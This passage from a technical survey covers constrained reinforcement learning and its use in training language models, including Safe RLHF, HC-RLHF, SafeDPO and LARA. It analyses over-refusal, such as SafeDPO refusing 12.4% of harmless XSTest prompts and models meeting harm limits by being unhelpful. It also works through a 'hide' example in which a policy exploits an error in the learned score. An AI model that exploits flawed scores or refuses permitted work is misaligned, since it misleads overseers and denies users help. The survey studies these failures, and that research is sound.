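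McMahan proves that approximation is possible in polynomial time for all these types. The method resembles McMahan's earlier one for deterministic policies, but the agent chooses and rounds a cost budget, not a required reward, for every state that might come next. The resulting policy earns at least the best constrained reward but may exceed the limits slightly. For a chance constraint with cost limit B, it guarantees

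Pr(total cost > B + ε) ≤ δ + ε.

This was the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints, which researchers had studied for more than a decade. It requires costs of moderate size and a fixed number of constraints. If the number of constraints grows with the problem, even finding a policy that roughly satisfies them is NP-hard.

The result matters more in theory than in practice. With one constraint and costs between 0 and 1, the running time grows as H⁷S⁶A/ε³ for H steps, S states and A actions. For 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, this is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, not counting the extra states that a chance constraint needs. The error ε also adds to the permitted probability, so a limit of one in a million is meaningful only if ε is smaller than that, which makes 1/ε³ larger than 10¹⁸.

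Learning a chance-constrained policy can also require a lot of data. Lu and Yi assume a simulator, a bounded number of possible next states for each action, and a planner that can solve the rounded problem. Apart from constants and logarithms, the samples needed per state-action pair are

1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²),

where ε is now the permitted loss of reward and ρ is a margin below the permitted violation probability. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the reward term is 100,000. If the permitted probability is 0.001, ρ cannot be larger than that, and the safety term is at least 10 million. They prove a matching lower bound, but it describes the worst case over problems with all permitted probabilities. A direct count of violations can be more economical when the permitted probability is tiny.

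### The defence of expectations

These results are one reason to use the ordinary floor. Because V_g is linear in the occupancy measure, a linear program solves the problem, strong duality holds, and one multiplier is enough for one constraint. Lu and Yi note that a chance constraint generally gives a non-convex set of feasible policies.

Expectations are also easier to estimate than averages over the worst runs. If a run's total lies between 0 and 10, then 10,000 runs give an estimate of V_g with a standard error of at most 0.05. An estimate of the average over the worst 0.1% of runs would use only ten of those 10,000.

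Expected costs also have the advantage of being additive. If two vehicles have expected costs of 0.3 and 0.5, their joint expected cost is 0.8, even if their accidents are correlated. But if each has a 1% chance of an accident, the chance that at least one has an accident can be anything from 1% to 2%, depending on how often both have one.

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) use this additivity to turn one budget into rules that the agent can check one state at a time. They give each state s an allowance L(s) for future cost, with the starting state's allowance no larger than the budget. A policy is safe if, in every state, its immediate expected cost plus the expected allowance of the next state is at most L(s). They need a feasible policy to construct the allowances, and allowances that are too tight may exclude the best policy.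 They also defend limits on totals, arguing that in many applications it is more natural to define safety over a whole run than for particular states and actions.

Many requirements are rates. A regulator may limit the number of accidents per million kilometres, and an operator with 10,000 independent vehicles will observe an average close to the expectation. If each vehicle in the fast/careful example tosses its own coin, the fleet's average utility has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the one-toss policy is nearly as predictable for the operator as the step-by-step policy. But if the operator tosses one coin and installs the resulting policy on every vehicle, the fleet's average is either 10 or 0. This defence of an expected-utility floor therefore depends on independent runs, but vehicles with the same software share its faults.

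Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, recommend limiting the total for quantities such as energy consumption and setting limits at each step to avoid accidents. This division is sensible, but a floor can also limit the probability of an accident, because that probability is an expectation. This works if the designer gives the accident its own constraint instead of mixing it with minor costs.

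Even with a limit at each step, the agent may react to a problem too late. A car that needs 20 steps to stop cannot avoid an obstacle by braking one step before reaching it. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected future cost in every state the agent visits.

### Safety from a state reached later

An ordinary floor applies to the expected total utility from the start of the run, so it can be too strict or too lax for an agent that has already reached a later state.

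*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example by Moshe Haviv in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability 1/2, the agent enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between a region that gives a reward of 10 per step and one that gives 20 but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The higher-reward region would satisfy the limit if the agent started at the point of choice. From the original start, however, the average would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the agent must choose the lower reward even though it already knows it has avoided the 20% region.

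Their second example has the opposite fault. The constraint allows a person to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and someone who lives modestly and does not win the lottery is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the average stays below 30% even if a winner is always broke, so the constraint does not stop a winner from squandering everything.

This happens because an optimal policy maximises r + λ*g in every state it can reach, where λ* is the Lagrange multiplier, so it trades utility against reward at the same rate in all of them. In the lottery example the constraint has slack, so λ* is 0 and the objective gives safety after winning no weight. When λ* is positive, the agent still gives up utility in a rare state whenever it gains more than λ* of reward per unit of utility lost. If the maximum total utility is 10, an emergency that occurs in one run out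 of a thousand can change V_g by at most 0.01, so a floor on V_g gives little protection in that emergency.

Requiring the limit to hold in every run prevents the winner from squandering the money, but no policy can meet that requirement in Haviv's example, because half of all runs exceed the limit whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to what the agent can control. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) traces the same difficulty to the multiplier, which depends on the starting state and the constraint level. An agent that restarts later with the old multiplier may no longer satisfy the original constraint.

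A more direct remedy is to require a floor after every history that can occur. Gan and Mandal (2026) study this version in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, with a cost limit θ(s) for each state s. Whenever the agent reaches s, its expected future cost must not exceed θ(s).

In the fast/careful example, this requirement distinguishes between policies that the ordinary floor does not. Suppose the expected future utility must be at least 6 at every point in the run. The step-by-step agent meets the requirement because its expected future utility is always exactly 6. The one-toss agent fails because its future utility is 0 after a single fast step. The budgeting agent meets the requirement because it goes fast early. The schedule that is careful for nine steps and fast from then on fails. For the delivery robot, the limit must depend on the state, since a broken robot cannot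 collect any more working steps.

Stationary policies are no longer enough. In Gan and Mandal's example, the process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3. There the agent can do nothing or take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The expected future cost must be 0 from state 1, but may be up to 1 from states 2 and 3. A stationary policy must act the same way in state 3 wherever the process started, so it must do nothing and earns 0. An agent with memory can take the rewarding action only when it came from state 2, which earns γ/2 in expectation, or 0.45 with γ = 0.9.

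Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy for this problem is NP-hard, but the problem becomes tractable if the policy can use memory. For each state, the algorithm approximates the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that a feasible policy can achieve from there. The agent starts with the best pair as its target. At each step, it uses the target to choose action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state, so it has to remember only the current target, not the whole history. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its policy comes within a chosen error of the best reward and of every cost limit.

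### When the environment changes

A constrained optimum usually lies exactly on the floor, since any surplus utility could buy more reward. It therefore has no reserve if the real environment is worse than the one used for training. The delivery robot with a floor of 4 takes the fast route with probability 1/4. If p is the probability of going fast and q the probability that the fast route breaks the robot, its utility is

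V_g = 5/(1 + 4pq).

In training, q is 1/4 and V_g is 4. If the real q is 1/2, V_g falls to 3.33, which is below the robot's floor.

A robust constrained Markov decision process requires the floor to hold for every transition model in an uncertainty set. If the designer allows any q up to 1/2, the robot may go fast with probability at most 1/8, which lowers its reward in the training environment from 2.2 to 2.11. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces robust decision processes to work published in 2005 and their combination with constraints to 2020.

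Combining robustness with a constraint is harder than handling either alone because reward and utility may have different worst cases. Heavy traffic may be worst for delivery times, while empty roads may be worst for injuries because everyone drives fast. Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, points out that standard robust methods therefore fail on the combined reward r + λg. The paper's algorithm instead applies the switching rule described earlier to the worst-case values, and finds a feasible policy within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε² iterations. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also does not rely on strong duality, whose usual proof needs values that are linear in a single set of occupancy measures.

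A robust policy is guaranteed to meet the floor only under the models in the set, and widening the set can make the floor unattainable. If the designer adds a model in which the careful route also has a 7% chance of breaking the delivery robot, even "always careful" has a worst-case utility of 3.9, so no policy can guarantee the floor of 4.

Engineers often vary the simulator at random during training. Mestres and colleagues varied pushes, friction and sensor errors for a humanoid robot, and thrust, drag and delays for a small drone. Both policies ran on real machines without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. The experiments did not meet all the conditions of the theorems, including the required number of runs per update. Random variation also trains the agent on an average over environments, so a policy can do well in most of them and still fall below its floor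 in the one where it is used.

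## Constraints in the training of language models

A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a given text. Most work on constraints treats a whole reply as one action, so the process ends after one step. The starting distribution is then over prompts, and V_r and V_g are the average reward and utility of a reply.

Nobody can write down the reward of a reply as a formula, so developers estimate it from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, fits a score r so that the first reply wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). A difference of 1 in the score means that 73% of judges prefer the higher-scoring reply. The language model then trains to raise its average score without moving far from a reference model,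 which is usually the same model before this stage. With a second learned score c for harm, the constrained problem is:

maximise E[r] − β·KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ d.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts, and β > 0 sets how much a departure costs.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this problem as a general method for training language models in *Safe RLHF*. They first required c ≤ 0 for every reply to every prompt, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average of c instead. Three months earlier, a forerunner, *BeaverTails* (2023), had trained a model with a learned harm score and an adjustable multiplier.

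Crowdworkers first marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

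Comparisons between replies do not fix the zero point of the harm score, so Dai and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the score above 0 for replies marked harmful and below 0 for the others. This has the same effect as comparing each reply with an imaginary one on the boundary between harmful and harmless.

During training, λ follows a moving average of the harm score. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that accept images, uses the update

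ln λ ← ln λ + αλ·(average harm above the limit),

where α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. The method also divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not make the updates larger.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful replies. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. This large improvement reflects new data and new prompts as well as the constraint.

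A comparison with fixed penalties comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. This is surprising because the divergence term removes the main theoretical objection to a fixed weight.

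### What the divergence term changes

Without the divergence term, the right weight can leave many policies tied, including some that miss the floor. With it, each weight has exactly one best policy. Let g be the utility, such as the negative of the harm score, and let s = r + λg. For a given prompt, define

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where y is a reply and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

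E[s] − β·KL(π, π_ref) = β ln Z − β·KL(π, π_λ).

The last divergence is zero only when π = π_λ, so π_λ is the only maximiser. The constrained optimum maximises this objective at λ = λ*, so it must be π_λ*. A designer who knows λ* can therefore recover the constrained solution by fixing the weight at λ*.

Suppose "fast" and "careful" are two replies to one prompt, with the usual scores: r = 1 and g = 0 for fast, r = 0.4 and g = 1 for careful. The average utility must be at least 0.6. The formula gives

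odds of careful = reference odds × exp((λ − 0.6)/β).

With even reference odds and β = 0.1, the careful reply needs odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so

λ = 0.6 + 0.1 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.64.

The entropy bonus gave the same number earlier because the divergence from a uniform reference is a constant minus the entropy. However, the required weight depends on the reference model. It is 0.86 if the reference model gives the careful reply 10% of the time, and 0.42 if it does so 90% of the time.

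A higher floor requires a higher weight (even reference odds again):

| Required share of careful replies | Weight λ |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 1.06 |
| 0.999999 | 1.98 |
| 1 | no finite weight |

With the divergence term, every reply the reference model can give has a nonzero probability at every finite weight. This is the curved case from the section on Slater's condition, where the multiplier has no finite value at the highest floor.

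The average utility rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of g divided by β. At the optimum here, this rate is 0.24/0.1 = 2.4, so an error of 0.01 in λ moves the careful share by about 0.024, rather than all the way to 0 or 1.

All seven fixed weights may have done worse because the grid contains only 1 and 2 between 0.5 and 5, and so could have missed the best weight in that range. Training also stops short of the exact optimum, and a multiplier that changes during training can lead to a different stopping point. The experiment shows that an adjustable multiplier removes the need to search for a weight, but it does not show that a well-chosen fixed weight would fail. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

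### Refusal as a Slater policy

A model that refuses every request is an obvious candidate for a Slater policy, as is one that always gives the reply with the lowest harm score. Either model shows that the harm limit can be met with a margin, if its replies score below the limit. Refusals may score too high if the limit is very strict.

Because of the divergence term, a policy can be used to bound λ* only if its divergence from the reference model is finite. A policy that refuses fails this condition if the reference model gives refusals zero probability. For the two replies above, the policy that always gives the careful reply has a margin of 0.4 and a value of 0.4 − 0.1 ln 2 ≈ 0.33, while the constrained optimum has a value of about 0.64. Dividing the difference in value by the margin gives the usual bound, λ* ≤ 0.77, which is a little above the true λ* of 0.64.

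Slater's condition is easy to satisfy because a model can refuse requests, but this also means that the model can meet a harm limit by being unhelpful. Only the reward for helpfulness discourages this, so the quality of the helpfulness score matters for safety training too.

### Stricter limits on harm

An average harm score measured during training may not hold on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It works in three steps:

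1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train under a pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average harm score.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average harm score over the test set. If it is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The bound in step 3 is the test average plus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation, m the number of test prompts and t a constant from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the limit is 0, the test average is −0.5 and s = 10. For 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 test prompts the bound is −0.30 and the model passes. With 400 it is +0.14, and the method rejects the same model for lack of evidence. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0 whatever the limit is, which is right only for a limit of 0.)

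With the permitted failure rate set at 10%, the method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of this would be only 4%. But every candidate passed its test, so the trials did not show whether the test can catch an unsafe model. In a second experiment, with one run for each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

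GPT-4 compared the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF models on 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF model more harmless in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF model more harmless in 29. For helpfulness, the figures were 55 and 30. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness must come from differences between the two training runs.

Unlike Dai and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues train the harm score on comparisons alone, so their limit of 0 need not match the boundary between harmful and harmless replies.

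A confident statement about an average also says little about the worst replies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare whole distributions of harm scores. Their method, RAD, sorts the scores of the reference model's replies and of the new model's replies, and compares them rank by rank. The constraint is

Σ w·[reference score − new score]₊ ≥ κ,

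where the sum runs over ranks, the weights w add up to 1 and κ is the required improvement. Putting more weight on high ranks emphasises the most harmful replies. One choice of weights corresponds to conditional value at risk.

This constraint counts only the ranks at which the new model improves, so a model can pass even if it gets much worse at other ranks. Suppose every reply of the reference model scores 0 and κ = 10. A new model that scores −12 on 90% of its replies and +100 on the rest has a counted improvement of 10.8, so it passes with equal weights. An ordinary limit of −10 on the average would reject it, because its average is only −0.8. The equal-weight version is weaker than the ordinary limit, since any model that meets the limit also meets the equal-weight version. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the uncounted deteriorations to vanish, and report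 that these typically approach zero by the end of training.

The versions that emphasise the worst replies did better. By the learned harm score, 93% of Safe RLHF's replies were safe, compared with 97% for conditional value at risk, 96% for three other versions, 94% for a linear weighting, 92% for equal weights and 88% for a version that uses a single rank. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, a GPT-4o-mini judge found the version with exponential weights less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28% of cases and more harmful in 20%, with ties in the rest. It found the version with equal weights more harmful than Safe RLHF slightly more often than less harmful.

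### A limit on every reply

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the original requirement that no reply may be harmful. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward of a reply as β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when people compare two replies to the same prompt, so the comparisons can train the language model without a reward model. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) had already adapted DPO to a safety constraint in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*.

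SafeDPO needs a helpfulness comparison and a harm label for each reply. It then edits the data:

- If people preferred a harmful reply to a harmless one, swap the two.
- If both replies are harmful, discard the pair.
- Otherwise, keep the pair as it is.

In theory, the best policy for the edited data gives harmful replies no probability. A large finite penalty comes close. Suppose rewards span a range of R, the reference model gives a harmless reply with probability at least δ for every prompt, and each harmful reply costs C. The optimal policy gives harmful replies a total probability of at most ε if

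C ≥ R + β ln((1−δ)/δ) + β ln((1−ε)/ε).

With R = 1, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a penalty of 2.84 is enough to reduce the probability of a harmful reply to one in a million. The corresponding bound in the previous section, which had no divergence term, required a weight of 900,000 for rewards of up to 10. The divergence term helps because it makes the probability of a harmful reply fall exponentially as the penalty increases. But this result holds for the exact optimum with correct labels, and a network trained on a finite data set may not come close to that optimum.

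To speed up learning, Kim and colleagues also ask for a wider gap in probability between the two replies when exactly one is harmful. They prove that this margin leaves the optimum unchanged, but in practice a very large margin made the model less helpful. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the objective, which is consistent with the proof.

According to a learned harm score, about 97% of SafeDPO's replies were harmless. In a smaller human evaluation, five annotators gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943, compared with 0.932 for Safe RLHF and 0.43 for the model before safety training. Helpfulness fell from 0.868 before safety training to 0.499 for SafeDPO and 0.497 for Safe RLHF. The automatic judges had not shown this loss, which is a reason to distrust their helpfulness ratings.

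The stricter limit also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, includes harmless questions such as how to kill someone in a video game. The model trained with SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, fully or in part, compared with 3.2% for the model trained with Safe RLHF. On the benchmark's unsafe prompts, all of the SafeDPO model's replies were harmless, compared with 84.5% of the Safe RLHF model's.

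### Setting the weight without retraining

Since a fixed weight can recover the constrained solution, a developer can also leave the language model unchanged and apply the weight when choosing among its replies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose this method, called LARA, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Average harm never rises as the weight λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the weight at which average harm meets the limit. The model then generates several replies to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure known as best-of-N.

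With best-of-N, the calibrated weight solves the constrained problem only approximately, although Chittepu and colleagues describe it as the solution. In the example of the fast and careful replies with λ = 0.64, the careful reply has the higher combined score, so best-of-2 returns it unless both samples are fast. The returned reply is then careful 75% of the time instead of 60%. With a weight below 0.6, it is careful only 25% of the time. No weight gives 60%, apart from ties at exactly 0.6. Over many prompts with different scores these jumps average out, and in the experiments the calibrated weight was close to the point where average harm crossed the limit.

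LARA with best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless by the learned scores, while Safe RLHF had the best combination of the two. Ratings from a GPT-4o-mini judge hardly differed between a weight of zero, the calibrated weight and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge barely separating helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. Their explanation is plausible, but meeting a limit on a learned score still made no visible difference to the judge's ratings, and human ratings would be needed to decide whether to trust the learned scores or the judge.

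### Whole conversations and several groups

Dai and colleagues trained on single replies and named longer conversations as future work. A user can spread a harmful request over several turns, each of which looks harmless. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) treat a conversation of any length as a discounted constrained Markov decision process, with the history as the state and the floor V_g ≥ b as the constraint.

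Their method uses judges' answers directly, without fitting a reward model. Judges compare two conversations for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also say whether a single conversation is harmless enough. If the relation between values and choices is known, the method can infer the difference in value between two conversations from the share of judges who prefer one of them. These differences replace the measured values in the natural policy gradient primal-dual method described earlier, and the judgements of single conversations supply the surplus or shortfall that adjusts λ.

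The proof of convergence assumes Slater's condition, a finite set of states, and policies that can set the action probabilities in each state freely, which a neural network cannot do. Discounting is also an imperfect fit for conversations, because with γ = 0.9, harm after 20 turns counts only 12% as much as the same harm at the start.

The second score can measure something other than harm, such as the preferences of a protected group, as in Latham and Moharrami's method, or helpfulness, as in their experiment. The experiment maximised an estimated safety score subject to a helpfulness floor of −0.6473, with two candidate replies per prompt. The reference policy scored −0.8867 for helpfulness and the trained policy −0.6479, which is 0.0006 below the floor. The estimated safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On new prompts, the trained policy met the floor.

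### Harm concentrated in a few prompts

A limit on average harm lets a model give harmful replies where they bring the most reward. Suppose each prompt has one harmless reply and one harmful reply, the reference model is equally likely to give either, and β = 0.1. The harmful reply is more helpful by 0.2 for 90% of prompts and by 1 for the other 10%, which might be requests for dangerous instructions that only the harmful reply answers. With λ = 0.64, the odds of a harmful reply are exp((gap − λ)/β), where the gap is the difference in helpfulness.

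| Share of prompts | Helpfulness gap | Harmful replies at λ = 0.64 | Weight that limits harm to 11% in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 97% | 1.21 |

Overall, about 11% of replies are harmful. This policy is optimal when the limit is set at that level, although it complies with almost every dangerous request. A separate limit for each group prevents this, but each group then needs its own weight.

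*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained models can look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. Its method sets one constraint per category, each with its own adaptive margin. The method can protect only the categories someone has defined, and harm can still concentrate within one of them.

Scores that can be negative allow a further kind of averaging, in which a very polite answer to one user can offset a dangerous answer to another. Under Safe RLHF's limit of 0, a model could score −2 on 90% of its replies and +18 on the rest and still meet the constraint. The indicator cost from the previous section would prevent this, but it would not measure how severe the harm is.

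The average also depends on the mix of prompts people send. The HC-RLHF guarantee assumes that this mix does not change after training, and Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Latham and Moharrami likewise state that their guarantee does not cover changes in the distribution of prompts, or individual prompts or replies.

### Errors in the harm score

Every limit in this section applies to a learned score or to labels that people assigned. The harm model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test replies correctly and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly.

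Training magnifies such errors. In the "hide" example from the case for constraints, suppose the reference model hides 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between fast and careful. Hiding has a reward of 1 and a recorded utility of 1, but a true utility of 0. With β = 0.1 and a floor of 0.6, the optimal policy hides 53% of the time, is fast 40% of the time and is careful 7% of the time. Its recorded utility is exactly 0.6, but its true utility is 0.07.

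Penalising divergence from the reference model more strongly reduces the damage. With β = 1, the share of hiding is 2% and the true utility is 0.58, but average reward falls from 0.96 to 0.65. The divergence term therefore offers some protection against errors in the score, but only if the reference model rarely gives replies that exploit them.

The bounds of Latham and Moharrami also allow a larger loss from errors in the harm score than from errors in the helpfulness score. In their setting, an error of ε in the objective's score lowers the objective by at most ε²/(2β), while the same error in the constrained score lowers it by up to ε times the largest multiplier the algorithm allows. If both errors are 0.05, β = 0.3 and the largest multiplier is 5, the two bounds are 0.004 and 0.25. The error in the constrained score can also make the policy miss the floor by 0.05. Developers with a fixed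 annotation budget therefore have a reason to spend more of it on harm labels.

In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train against the worst utility function within a chosen distance of the estimated one. If the score completely misses a kind of harm, a utility function that accounts for that harm may lie outside that distance.

### Practice at AI developers

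Research papers give only a second-hand picture of how companies train their assistants. According to the HC-RLHF paper, early systems used a single reward model for both instruction-following and safety, sometimes trained on separate data sets for helpfulness and harm. Later systems used separate models for the two, with some adding the models' outputs together and others using the safety model as a constraint.

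Accounts of Meta's Llama 2 conflict. The introduction of the HC-RLHF paper lists it among systems that combine two scores heuristically, but the related work section lists it among those that use the safety score as a constraint. Dai and colleagues describe its weights as manually adjusted. They also mention that OpenAI and Anthropic reported using prompts from adversarial testing in this stage of training, but this choice of data does not imply a limit on expected harm.

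None of these papers reports training a deployed commercial assistant under an explicit limit on expected harm. The experiments described here used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the method works for the largest models or is used to train them.
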